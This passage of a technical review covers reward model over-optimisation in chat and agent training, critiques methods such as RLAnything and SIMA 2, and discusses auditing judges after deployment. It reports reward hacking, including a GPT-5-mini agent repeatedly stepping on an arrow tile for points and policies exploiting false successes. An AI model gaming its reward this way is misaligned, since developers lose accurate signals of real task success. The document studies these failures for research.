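| 8 | 7.7% | 0.89 | 91% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.92 | 82% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.96 | 37% |

The agent improves a great deal as the number of attempts rises to eight. Beyond that, extra attempts mostly give the reward model more chances to pick a failed attempt that it has scored as a success, and with 100 attempts the agent does slightly worse than with one. The reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the agent was still improving.

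Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In an idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(κr̂), where r̂ is the attempt's score and κ sets how strongly training favours high-scoring attempts. False successes make up 7% of the agent's attempts at κ = 10 and 79% at κ = 50, and the rest are true successes. The reward model's accuracy therefore falls from 99% on the original attempts to 21% on the agent's attempts at κ = 50.

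### Over-optimisation in chat models

Researchers use the term over-optimisation for this rise and fall in the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known early measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of chat responses, then optimised a language model against these smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

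They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α describes the initial gain and β the damage from the reward model's errors. The constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.8 for 5 samples and 3.6 for 100, and the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

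Larger reward models and more training data both gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, but in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Random errors alone may not explain why the true score falls. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high score still raises the true score, but by less than the reward model predicts. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a similar result for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward errors that average zero leave the expected policy update unchanged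 and add only variance, which shrinks as the agent makes more attempts. The false successes in the example do more damage because their errors always raise the reward, and the policy can learn to repeat them.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

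√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Moving the policy further stops helping once K exceeds about ln M. They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain followed √ln M closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels were free of noise. From the smallest dataset to the largest, M grew 500-fold but √ln M by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

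These limits apply to comparisons collected in advance. In joint training, the developer keeps collecting labels as the policy changes. Aouad and colleagues leave this case open.

### Low error can still mean high regret

*Regret* is the true reward of the best available policy minus the true reward of the policy the developer ends up with. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

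A short calculation shows why. Let ε be the reward model's mean absolute error on the attempts in its training distribution. Let C be the largest factor by which the learned policy or the best policy makes any attempt more common than it was in that distribution. The reward model's average error on either policy's own attempts is then at most Cε. According to the reward model, the learned policy is at least as good as the best one, so its true reward can fall short by no more than the two errors combined:

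regret ≤ 2Cε

With an error of 0.01 and C = 5, the regret is at most 0.1. With C = 100, the bound is 2, which is uninformative if rewards run from 0 to 1. The worst case can happen. A reward model that gives the maximum score to a worthless 1% of attempts and scores the rest correctly has an error of 0.01, but a policy that produces only those attempts gets the maximum score and a true reward of zero.

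A new environment makes this worse because it can lead to attempts that never appeared in the training data. C is then infinite, however small ε is. Aouad and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the most likely reward estimate can fail even though the estimate converges to the true reward. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers scores where there is little data, succeeds if the data cover enough of what a good policy would do.

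A reward model's accuracy on the current policy's attempts matters more than its accuracy on older attempts. In chat experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models that were accurate on a standard dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

One remedy is to reweight the old data and retrain the reward model on it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each labelled response by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the original policy was. Retraining after every few policy updates improved results on summarisation and chat. However, reweighting cannot supply labels for behaviour that the original policy never produced.

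### What happens when agents train

Over-optimisation also occurs in agents. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent trained on step scores from a frozen reward model, which was itself trained on 10,000 attempts. The step scores on validation data kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to too little training data for the reward model. Scores from several reward models trained on different parts of the data also all kept rising, so the models apparently shared the same errors.

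Step scores seem especially vulnerable to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report that using process reward models in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can lead to severe hacking, and that scoring only the finished answer sometimes works better. They suggest that a shortage of step labels may be the cause.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's mistakes change during training. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and mapped the descriptions by similarity. In the simulated shop and a search environment, the main clusters moved substantially as training progressed. In ALFWorld and the science laboratory, they overlapped more but still shifted.

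The method trains the agent together with a critic, a model that describes in words what went wrong. The agent makes an attempt, the critic writes eight diagnoses, and the agent tries again with each one. The critic's reward depends on how much the environment's score improves from the first attempt to the second. The table shows results for an agent with 4 billion parameters.

| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the agent |
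|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science laboratory | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

A frozen critic gave worse results than no critic in two of the four environments. A 7-billion-parameter agent also did best with the trained critic in every environment, and in the science laboratory the frozen critic again gave worse results than no critic.

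Li and colleagues conclude that a frozen critic's advice becomes stale. That may be true, but their frozen critic was apparently an ordinary language model that had never been trained as a critic, so the comparison mixes the effect of keeping the critic up to date with the effect of training it at all. A cleaner test would be to train a critic alongside the agent, freeze it halfway, and see whether the agent's progress slows. The critic also gives advice instead of scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

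Updating both models together can be unstable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating a chat reward model and updating the policy, which works better than training on preferences collected beforehand. Earlier methods of this kind improved at first, then collapsed after some number of batches. A small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse.

### How RLAnything updates both models

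In *RLAnything* (February 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the policy, the reward model and the tasks in one loop. They tested it on computer use (with the OSWorld benchmark), ALFWorld and coding.

In each round, the agent makes eight attempts at each of a dozen or more tasks. A verifier gives every attempt an outcome O, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model is a language model that reasons about each step and then answers 1 if the step was good, or −1 if it was a mistake or made no progress. It evaluates every step three times. If Sᵢⱼ is the j-th evaluation of step i and m is the number of evaluations, the policy's reward for that step is

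Rᵢ = O + λ · (Sᵢ₁ + … + Sᵢₘ) / m

with λ = 1 and m = 3. The policy then becomes more likely to take steps whose reward is above the average for the same step number in the other attempts at that task.

The reward model gets its own reward for each evaluation:

reward for Sᵢⱼ = Rᵢ · Sᵢⱼ

Wang and colleagues call this consistency feedback, because an evaluation gets a higher reward when it agrees with the outcome and the other evaluations. Suppose the agent takes a potato out of the fridge, forgets to heat it, and fails. Two evaluations rate taking the potato as good and one rates it as bad, so the step's reward is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. The two positive evaluations each get −2/3, and the negative one gets +2/3.

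The training therefore pushes the reward model towards scoring a step's value under the current policy instead of its correctness. That value changes as the agent improves, which is a good reason to keep updating the reward model.

With λ = 1, the evaluations can't reverse the sign set by the outcome, because their average lies between −1 and 1. But with a larger λ, such as 4, the same potato step gets −1 + 4/3 = +1/3, so the loop rewards the two approving evaluations. When Wang and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 4 in ALFWorld, the reward model's accuracy rose from 55.5% to 57.4% on steps but fell from 62.4% to 60.2% on outcomes.

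The reward model also learns nothing from a step when all three evaluations of it agree, because it learns by comparing them and matching evaluations get the same reward. If the reward model confidently approves a bad step, the loop won't correct the mistake until at least one evaluation differs.

The third part of the loop changes the tasks. A small language model writes a harder version of a task when the agent succeeds on more than 80% of its attempts, and an easier version when the agent succeeds on fewer than 20%. To do this, it uses a summary of the mistakes the reward model found. The loop accepts a harder version only if the agent's success rate falls but stays above 20%, and an easier one only if the rate rises but stays below 80%.

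This adjustment is meant to help both the agent and the reward model. If nearly every attempt at a task fails, the reward model is trained on almost no successful steps and can do well by rejecting everything. Wang and colleagues prove that training then puts almost all its weight on recognising bad steps, and that it puts almost all its weight on recognising good steps when nearly every attempt succeeds.

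### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

Let p₊ be the probability that one evaluation approves of a step from a successful attempt, and p₋ the probability that one evaluation rejects a step from a failed attempt. Let A be the probability that the successful attempt's step gets the higher average score. Wang and colleagues prove that A approaches 1 as the number of evaluations grows if and only if p₊ + p₋ > 1. In that case,

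A ≥ 1 − exp(−m(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² / 4)

This guarantee is weak with the three evaluations per step that the experiments used. If p₊ = p₋ = 0.6, the bound is 1 − exp(−0.03), or about 3%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 evaluations per step.

The bound is also very loose. Under the theorem's assumptions, the exact figure for three evaluations is about 54%. The two steps tie 28% of the time, and the wrong one scores higher 18% of the time.

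A more serious problem is the assumption that each evaluation errs independently with the same probability. Suppose the reward model is always right about 60% of steps and always wrong about the other 40%. Both p₊ and p₋ are still 0.6, but A stays at 36% however many times the evaluations are repeated. More evaluations average out random errors but leave persistent ones, which a policy trained on the scores will learn to exploit.

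### Did the reward model become more accurate?

Wang and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Step accuracy measures agreement with a stronger language model's judgement of each step, and outcome accuracy measures how well the step scores predict the verifier's result.

| Measure | Before training | Reward model trained with the agent | Tasks adjusted as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, steps | 86.0% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
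| Computer use, outcomes | 55.2% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| ALFWorld, steps | 47.0% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| ALFWorld, outcomes | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.5% |

These measurements come from held-out tasks. The computer-use tasks involve several programs at once, a category absent from training. The ALFWorld tasks are the benchmark's official out-of-distribution set, which uses the same game engine as the training tasks. The improvement also held with a different judge and with a different agent. With step labels from a different model, step accuracy rose from 83.4% to 89.9% for computer use and from 40.5% to 52.2% for ALFWorld. On attempts by a Llama agent in ALFWorld, it rose from 56.5% to 72.7%.

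However, the attempts in the main test came from the agents' starting models, apparently before any of this training. The test therefore shows that the reward model got better at judging attempts like those it began with. It does not show whether the reward model stayed accurate on the trained agents' attempts, where over-optimisation would appear.

The outcome figures are also low. The starting agent failed about 84% of the held-out computer tasks, so if outcome accuracy is the share of correct predictions, a model that always predicted failure might score much higher than 60.4%. Success recall and failure recall would settle this, but the paper reports neither.

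The agent made most of its improvement without joint training. On held-out ALFWorld tasks, its success rate rose from 44.9% to 59.3% with a frozen reward model, to 61.8% when the reward model trained too, and to 63.6% with adjusted tasks. On held-out computer tasks, it rose from 16.1% to 19.8%, 20.0% and 21.3% respectively. The 0.2-point gain from joint training on the computer tasks is less than one task in 139. The frozen version also used the verifier's outcomes, which probably limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model.

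### When the outcome check is missing or wrong

Wang and colleagues also trained an agent on the reward model's step scores alone, and it outperformed one trained only on the verifier's outcomes. They present this as a way to train agents without hand-written checks. But the reward model had already been optimised in the full loop, which uses those checks, so the experiment doesn't show that the loop could have started without them.

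The formulas suggest it would struggle. Without O, a step's reward is the average of the three evaluations. If two of them are wrongly positive, the average is +1/3, so the loop rewards the two wrong evaluations and penalises the right one. The reward model would learn to agree with the majority of its own evaluations, even when that majority is wrong.

In mathematics, *Co-RL* (2026) examines a method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. As training continued, the method increasingly reinforced wrong majority answers, and performance eventually collapsed. When two models from different families supplied each other's rewards instead, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark ended about 22 points higher. But a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the strongest judges of computer-use agents tend to fail on the same attempts.

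Other recent methods also tie rewards partly to an independent check. *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent and an evaluator on the same attempts, with a penalty if the evaluator's step scores don't add up to the outcome reward. For the first few passes through the data, the agent learns from the outcome alone, which gives the evaluator time to improve before the agent learns from its scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will respond, bases part of the reward on fixed rules so that the model can't earn all of it by exploiting a judge's biases.

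An inaccurate outcome check is harder to notice than a missing one. If a verifier flips 10% of outcomes at random in both directions, the average outcome signal shrinks by a fifth but keeps the correct sign. Systematic mistakes, such as rejecting every correct answer with unexpected wording, don't average out. In RLAnything, the outcome determines the sign of the reward, so the reward model would learn the verifier's systematic mistakes and then reinforce them in the agent.

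In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted small grid worlds in which the agent sees a fixed reward that differs from a hidden reward measuring what the designer wanted. In one of them, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow to collect the points repeatedly. When they trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, the visible reward rose but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. The experiments used no reward model, but one trained to match the visible reward would have the same fault, and retraining it on new attempts would not help.

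### New tasks under the same rules

RLAnything adjusts the agent's tasks during training but never changes the environment's dynamics, although its title describes the system as "completely dynamic". In ALFWorld, the rewriting model changes which object the agent must move or where it should go. For example, it replaced the remote control with a credit card in a task that asked the agent to put a remote control in an armchair. The house contains only one credit card, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to 25%. In the computer tasks, the model adds or removes hints, or switches to a prepared variant with its own verifier. One variant asks the agent to rename a spreadsheet column after copying it.

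These changes affect the instructions and the difficulty, but commands and programs still work as before, so a reward model could do well by scoring actions and ignoring their results. In principle, the same loop could edit the game's rules as well as its goals. For example, a kitchen with a faulty microwave would count as a harder task if the agent still succeeded on more than 20% of its attempts.

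### A general model as the judge in new worlds

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) took a different approach, using a reward model that was not specific to any environment. The agent plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. To help it learn in an unfamiliar game, one copy of Google's general model Gemini suggests tasks, and another watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The team doesn't describe updating the reward model during this process.

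The main test used ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. The game's menus, objects and mechanics were new to the agent, so the change of environment was much larger than in RLAnything. The agent at first reached a score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it reached that score on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

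These results are scores from the same Gemini-based reward model that provided the training signal. In the example at the start of this section, such a score would also have risen steadily as the agent's successes went from mostly true to mostly false. The agent's higher score than the human players is also hard to interpret, because the scoring rubric penalises unnecessary actions too.

The SIMA Team does not report how accurate these rewards are. It says only that it adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of attempts. It could have checked the rewards further, since it had programs that detect success in some ASKA tasks by reading on-screen text, and it used human raters in other games.

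The agent's progress in the game is some evidence that it really improved. After a separate run in which Gemini also chose the tasks, people guided the agent through ASKA with instructions. It progressed much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. Gemini's scores don't determine whether a shelter gets built, so the rewards must have been accurate enough to teach some useful skills. It is unknown how often the rewards were wrong, or whether they became less accurate as the agent improved.

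The team also trained the agent in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and tested it in natural landscapes. The published scores rose on most test tasks, but they again appear to come from the Gemini judge. Independent checks are harder here because a generated world has no list of facts that a program could inspect, such as whether the agent has reached the red mushroom.

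## Detecting and correcting a failing reward model after deployment

A reward model can start to fail after deployment even if it is unchanged, because its environment keeps changing. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives software upgrades and new applications as examples, and criticises earlier work for treating the digital world as static. Reliable labels are scarcest right after a change, because the existing labels come from the old environment and people need time to produce new ones.

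Suppose an agent does office tasks and truly succeeds 10% of the time. The judge that scores it has a success recall of 0.98 and a failure recall of 0.60. Then an update to the spreadsheet program makes it display "Saved" before it has written the file. When the write fails, the last screenshot looks just like that of a success, so the judge's failure recall slips to 0.50. The developer's response has four steps:

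1. Notice that something may have changed.
2. Label a random sample of current attempts.
3. Estimate how often the judge is now wrong, separately for successes and failures.
4. Move the acceptance threshold, retrain the judge or stop using its scores.

### What unlabelled attempts can show

Three warning signs do not require labels: inputs that differ from the training data, a shift in the distribution of scores, and disagreement between models that used to agree. All three are available immediately and take few resources to check, so they are useful for early detection, but none of them measures accuracy.

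In the office example, the share of attempts that the judge accepts rises from 45.8% to 54.8% after the update. The same rise would occur if the judge had stayed the same and the agent's success rate had risen from 10% to about 25%. A steady score distribution does not show that the judge is still reliable either. If the agent's success rate had fallen from 25% to 10% while the judge's failure recall also fell, the share of accepted attempts would have stayed at about 55%.

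Unfamiliar inputs are a similarly weak sign that the reward model is failing. A new colour scheme makes every screenshot unfamiliar without affecting whether the agent succeeds, and the false "Saved" message misleads the reward model even though it looks familiar. A second judge would probably make the same mistake, since strong judges tend to fail on the same attempts.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption that settles how the correct labels depend on the new inputs. This is true even for someone who knows everything about the old inputs and labels, and the full distribution of the new inputs.

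Their own method makes such an assumption. It uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy, then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new examples above that threshold. On image and text classification, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the office example, though, a judge that confidently accepts the "Saved" message would get a high accuracy estimate. *Suitability Filter* (2025) addresses only the easier question of whether accuracy has fallen, but without labels it also has to rely on assumptions about the change.

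Signals from inside the agent can help a developer decide which attempts to inspect first. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates a robot's progress from the internal activations of its policy. The researchers trained it on three of six tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The average AUC on the held-out tasks was 0.81, meaning the monitor misordered about one in five pairs of positive and negative examples. Measuring this required labels for the held-out tasks.

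### What 100 labels can measure

If a judge's accuracy is A and the developer estimates it by labelling n randomly chosen attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(A(1 − A)/n).

| Labels | Margin at 90% accuracy | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.5 points |

A developer who audits 100 attempts before a change and 100 after it would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about half the time at the usual 5% significance level. At the pace of the OSReward annotators, every 100 labels would take one person about two weeks.

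If a reward model's accuracy falls by one percentage point a day and ten labels arrive each day, the average over the last 100 labels is about five points out of date. Averaging over fewer labels gives a more current but noisier estimate. With accuracy near 80%, the best compromise is about 70 labels, and the typical error is still about six points. To reduce it further, the developer has to label faster or slow the changes down, for example by delaying software updates until an audit is complete.

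Overall accuracy can also hide whether success recall or failure recall has changed. In the office example, 100 random attempts contain about 10 successes and 90 failures. A measured failure recall of 60% then has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the drop the developer wants to detect. Success recall is even less certain. A judge that accepts all ten successes could have a true recall as low as 74%, since a judge with that recall would accept all ten about one time in twenty.

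### Correcting an observed success rate

When the developer knows both recalls, a simple formula recovers the agent's true success rate from the share of attempts the judge accepts. Let p be the true success rate, S the success recall and F the failure recall. The judge accepts a share S of the successes and a share 1 − F of the failures, so the observed rate is

a = p·S + (1 − p)(1 − F)

and solving for p gives

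p = (a + F − 1) / (S + F − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The paper also shows that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − F)/(2 − S − F). For the office judge this threshold is 95%, so its uncorrected rate is too high for almost every agent.

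The correction works well before the update and badly after it:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Failure recall | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Observed rate | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| Correction using 0.98 and 0.60 | 0.058 / 0.58 = 10% | 0.148 / 0.58 ≈ 25% |

After the update, the corrected rate is still closer to the true rate than the observed rate is, but the correction makes the estimate of change less accurate. The observed rate rises by 9 points and the corrected rate by more than 15, although the agent hasn't improved.

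The formula divides by J = S + F − 1, which magnifies any mistake in the recalls. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error from outdated or borrowed recalls grows in proportion to 1/J. In a case study on question answering rather than agents, one judge had a J of 0.18 on one model's biology answers and 0.53 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same recalls can reverse their ranking, and Fiedler found a case where the corrected scores ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

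Lee, Zeng and colleagues say that the correction stays unbiased when the new data differ from the labelled data. This is true if the judge's recalls stay the same, as they do when its verdict depends only on whether the attempt really succeeded. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call the corresponding kind of change *label shift*, in which the proportions of successes and failures change but each looks the same as before. The false "Saved" message violates this condition because it creates a new kind of failure.

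A defect rate estimated from a judge's reports cannot be corrected when the judge reports no failures, because the correction formula then returns a rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of deployed transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

Even with the right formula, it may be better to use 100 fresh labels to count successes directly. In the office example before the update, a direct count has a margin of error of about 6 points. Using the same labels to estimate the recalls and then applying the correction gives a margin of about 16 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The correction saves labels only if the developer can reuse old recalls, which is unsafe after the environment changes.

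In Fiedler's simulations, another estimator held up better. It starts from the success rate among the labelled attempts and adjusts it if the judge accepts a different share of them than of all attempts:

p̂ = p_labelled + λ(a_all − a_labelled)

where λ depends on how informative the judge is. For the office judge, this narrows the margin only from 5.9 to about 5.5 points, because its verdicts are weak evidence. Labelling different attempts helps more. Nearly all the true successes are among the attempts the judge accepts, so the developer could label 85 accepted and 15 rejected attempts, then weight each group by its share of the total. That would reduce the margin to about 4.3 points.

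### Moving the threshold or stopping

If the judge still ranks successes above failures but its scores have drifted up or down, a new threshold is enough. General models used as judges without reward training often need one even without drift. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that these models' scores on robot tasks are not calibrated measures of progress.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set a threshold that limits how often a monitor stops an attempt that would have succeeded. The method works on attempts in progress and treats the underlying reward model as a black box:

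1. Collect labelled attempts with their step scores and split them into two groups.
2. On the first group, train a simple classifier for each step. From its output, calculate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed attempt than in a successful one.
3. For each successful attempt in the second group, record the highest value this ratio reaches at any step.
4. Set the threshold high enough that, with probability 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful attempts would ever exceed it.

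In tests on six datasets with three agents, a few hundred labelled attempts were enough to control false alarms. On one dataset, stopping unpromising attempts early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

The second group needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successes, or 59 if both error levels, α and δ, are 5%. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would need about 590 labelled attempts to produce that many. A developer who cares more about missed failures can swap the roles of success and failure, which reduces the requirement to about 66 labelled attempts. In either case, the guarantee applies only to attempts like the labelled ones, so it may no longer hold after the next software update.

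Changing the threshold can't fix a reward model that ranks attempts wrongly. If the exits in a two-exit world have swapped and the reward model still prefers "right", every threshold either fails to separate the attempts or separates them the wrong way round. The developer then has to retrain the reward model, and should stop using its scores in the meantime. Stopping is also the safe choice when an audit can't rule out that J is close to zero. The developer should probably stop training on the scores before they stop using them to choose among five attempts, because a bad choice affects one task, while a policy trained on bad scores carries the mistake into later tasks.

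### Ways to adapt the reward model

The main methods of adaptation differ in what they need from the new environment.

| Method | New data | How soon it acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the prompt | One labelled attempt | At once | The example may lower accuracy |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | One or a few demonstrations | After a short training run | Demonstrations contain no failures |
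| Meta-learning with old labels | Unlabelled attempts | After retraining | It can reinforce a wrong ranking |
| Continued training with replay | Labelled successes and failures | After people label the attempts | Old labels can outweigh new ones |
| Test-time adaptation | None beyond the attempt itself | During the attempt | It learns nothing about which outcomes count as success |

Few-shot fine-tuning has produced large gains on robots. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), Tan, Chen and colleagues first trained a reward model on more than 3,400 hours of video to compare two moments in an attempt. If Φ is progress from 0 to 1, the model learns to predict

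H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) when progress rises

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before when progress falls

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 covers half the remaining distance, so H = 0.5. For each new task, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a single human demonstration, minimising the squared error in H. One demonstration provides a lot of training data because it contains many pairs of moments.

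On three real tasks, robots trained with the adapted model succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% without this adaptation. These figures measure the policy's success, not the reward model's accuracy. The researchers say the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones. The system declares a task complete when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95. A failed attempt that the model mistakenly scores that high therefore earns the full reward, and a successful demonstration gives the model no example of such a failure.

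The model has a partial safeguard that needs no labels. It estimates progress twice, once forward from the starting image and once backward from an image of the goal. If the two estimates disagree, an optional rule gives the new estimate less weight. This should catch some unfamiliar scenes, but not those where both estimates are wrong in the same way.

Putting an example in the prompt is faster than fine-tuning but has a weaker record. *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of robot videos with new scenes, tasks or robots, measuring the rank correlation between the model's progress scores and the order of the frames. Adding one labelled example raised the correlation on four sets and lowered it on five, and the average rose only from 0.283 to 0.287. The example came from the original environment, so one from the new environment might have helped more.

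Meta-learning trains a model so that a later update will be useful. An early example is *MetaRM*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), which tries to adapt a reward model using unlabelled responses from the current policy and the original labelled pairs. Each update has four steps:

1. Score several new responses to the same prompt and measure how far apart the scores are.
2. Temporarily change the model's parameters in the direction that spreads those scores further apart.
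3. Calculate the usual error on the old labelled pairs with these temporary parameters.
4. Apply the resulting correction to the original parameters.

Dou and colleagues' method gives more weight to old pairs that also help the reward model distinguish between new responses. They tested it only on chat and summarisation. On harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's 48% of the time after one round, 72% after three and 68% after four. With only 100 prompts, the final drop could be due to chance, but the win rate also fell in the last round on the other two datasets. The reward kept rising in the last round of chat training, and they still depend on people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

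The method's main weakness is that it can spread scores further apart without making them more accurate. If a reward model wrongly gives higher scores to attempts that end with a false "Saved" message, spreading the scores apart would make the error larger. Labels from the old environment wouldn't correct this, because the message was reliable there.

*VITA*, the method that Ziakas and Russo propose, uses meta-learning to adapt during a single attempt. A frozen image-and-text model turns each frame and the instruction into a vector z. A small network f, with parameters θ, then takes one training step per frame on a loss that needs no labels:

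θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇‖f(P_K zₜ; θₜ₋₁) − P_V zₜ‖²

Here η is the step size, and the matrices P_K and P_V produce two different views of the same frame. The updated network then estimates progress. The original training used 2,986 expert demonstrations with one type of robot. During that training, the researchers chose the matrices and the starting parameters so that these label-free steps would also improve the progress estimates.

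*VITA* beat an ordinary recurrent network, which remembers earlier frames without changing its parameters, on five of the nine shifted sets, though its average correlation was slightly lower (0.679 against 0.683). *VITA* gave experts a higher correlation than a heavily randomised controller in all five comparisons, while the recurrent network did so in four. Much of the benefit seems to come from memory, since *VITA* did worse when the researchers reset the small network at every frame. *VITA*'s training steps contain no information about whether the task succeeded, so it can't learn from them that a rule has changed. Ziakas and Russo warn that updating a model at every step may be unsafe in deployment.

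### Continued training and forgetting

Once people have labelled enough new attempts, the developer can continue training the reward model on them. This risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data destroys what a model learned earlier. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data.

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, measured forgetting separately in the reward model and the policy. The agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence, and the system kept all its earlier experience for replay. For the reward model, Nijjer measured the gap between the predicted reward at true successes and at steps with no reward, then divided the gap at the end of training by the gap just after the agent had learned the task. On the task the agent always forgot, this ratio was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 in three runs, so the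 gap was still about as large as when the agent had just learned the task. The policy's final scores on that task were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

The reward predictions also stayed accurate on the deteriorated policy's attempts, with a gap of 0.87 compared with 0.90 on the stored attempts, and the model did not reward any failures. A fall in an agent's success rate therefore doesn't show that its reward model has forgotten anything. These are small experiments, and the simulator supplied a correct reward at every step. Without replay, training on a new task overwrote the internal representations that the old task depended on.

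The training method may also matter. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models and simulated robots on examples of a new task caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning caused less. Those tests covered policies rather than reward models, but the tool-use judges that Li, Yao and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Replay can also preserve rules that no longer hold. Suppose half of the attempts that end with "Saved" now fail. If the developer mixes 100 new attempts with 900 old ones that look the same and all succeeded, the best prediction for such an attempt is a 95% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. Adding the program's version number to the record would let the reward model predict a different chance for each version. Otherwise the developer has to drop the old attempts that the update affects and keep the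 rest.

Some methods update a reward model continually without labelling the agent's attempts. In *ProgAgent* (2026), Tan, Adineera and Kim train a robot reward model on expert videos while the policy learns a series of tasks. A second loss pushes the model's predictions on the policy's own attempts towards a mean of zero with high uncertainty:

L = L_expert + β·L_push

This lowers the model's scores for states that no expert video shows as soon as the policy reaches them. But it also lowers the scores of the policy's real successes, a problem Bahdanau and colleagues also faced in their block world. Tan, Adineera and Kim report less forgetting and better performance than other methods, but these results are for the agent, not the reward model. Their replay protects the policy, while the reward model keeps training on the expert videos.

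### When users want something different

All these methods assume that the goal has stayed the same. If users change their minds about what they want, the reward model can become wrong even though the environment, the agent and every recorded attempt stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the extreme case in which every label flips but the inputs don't change, so no analysis of the inputs could detect the change.

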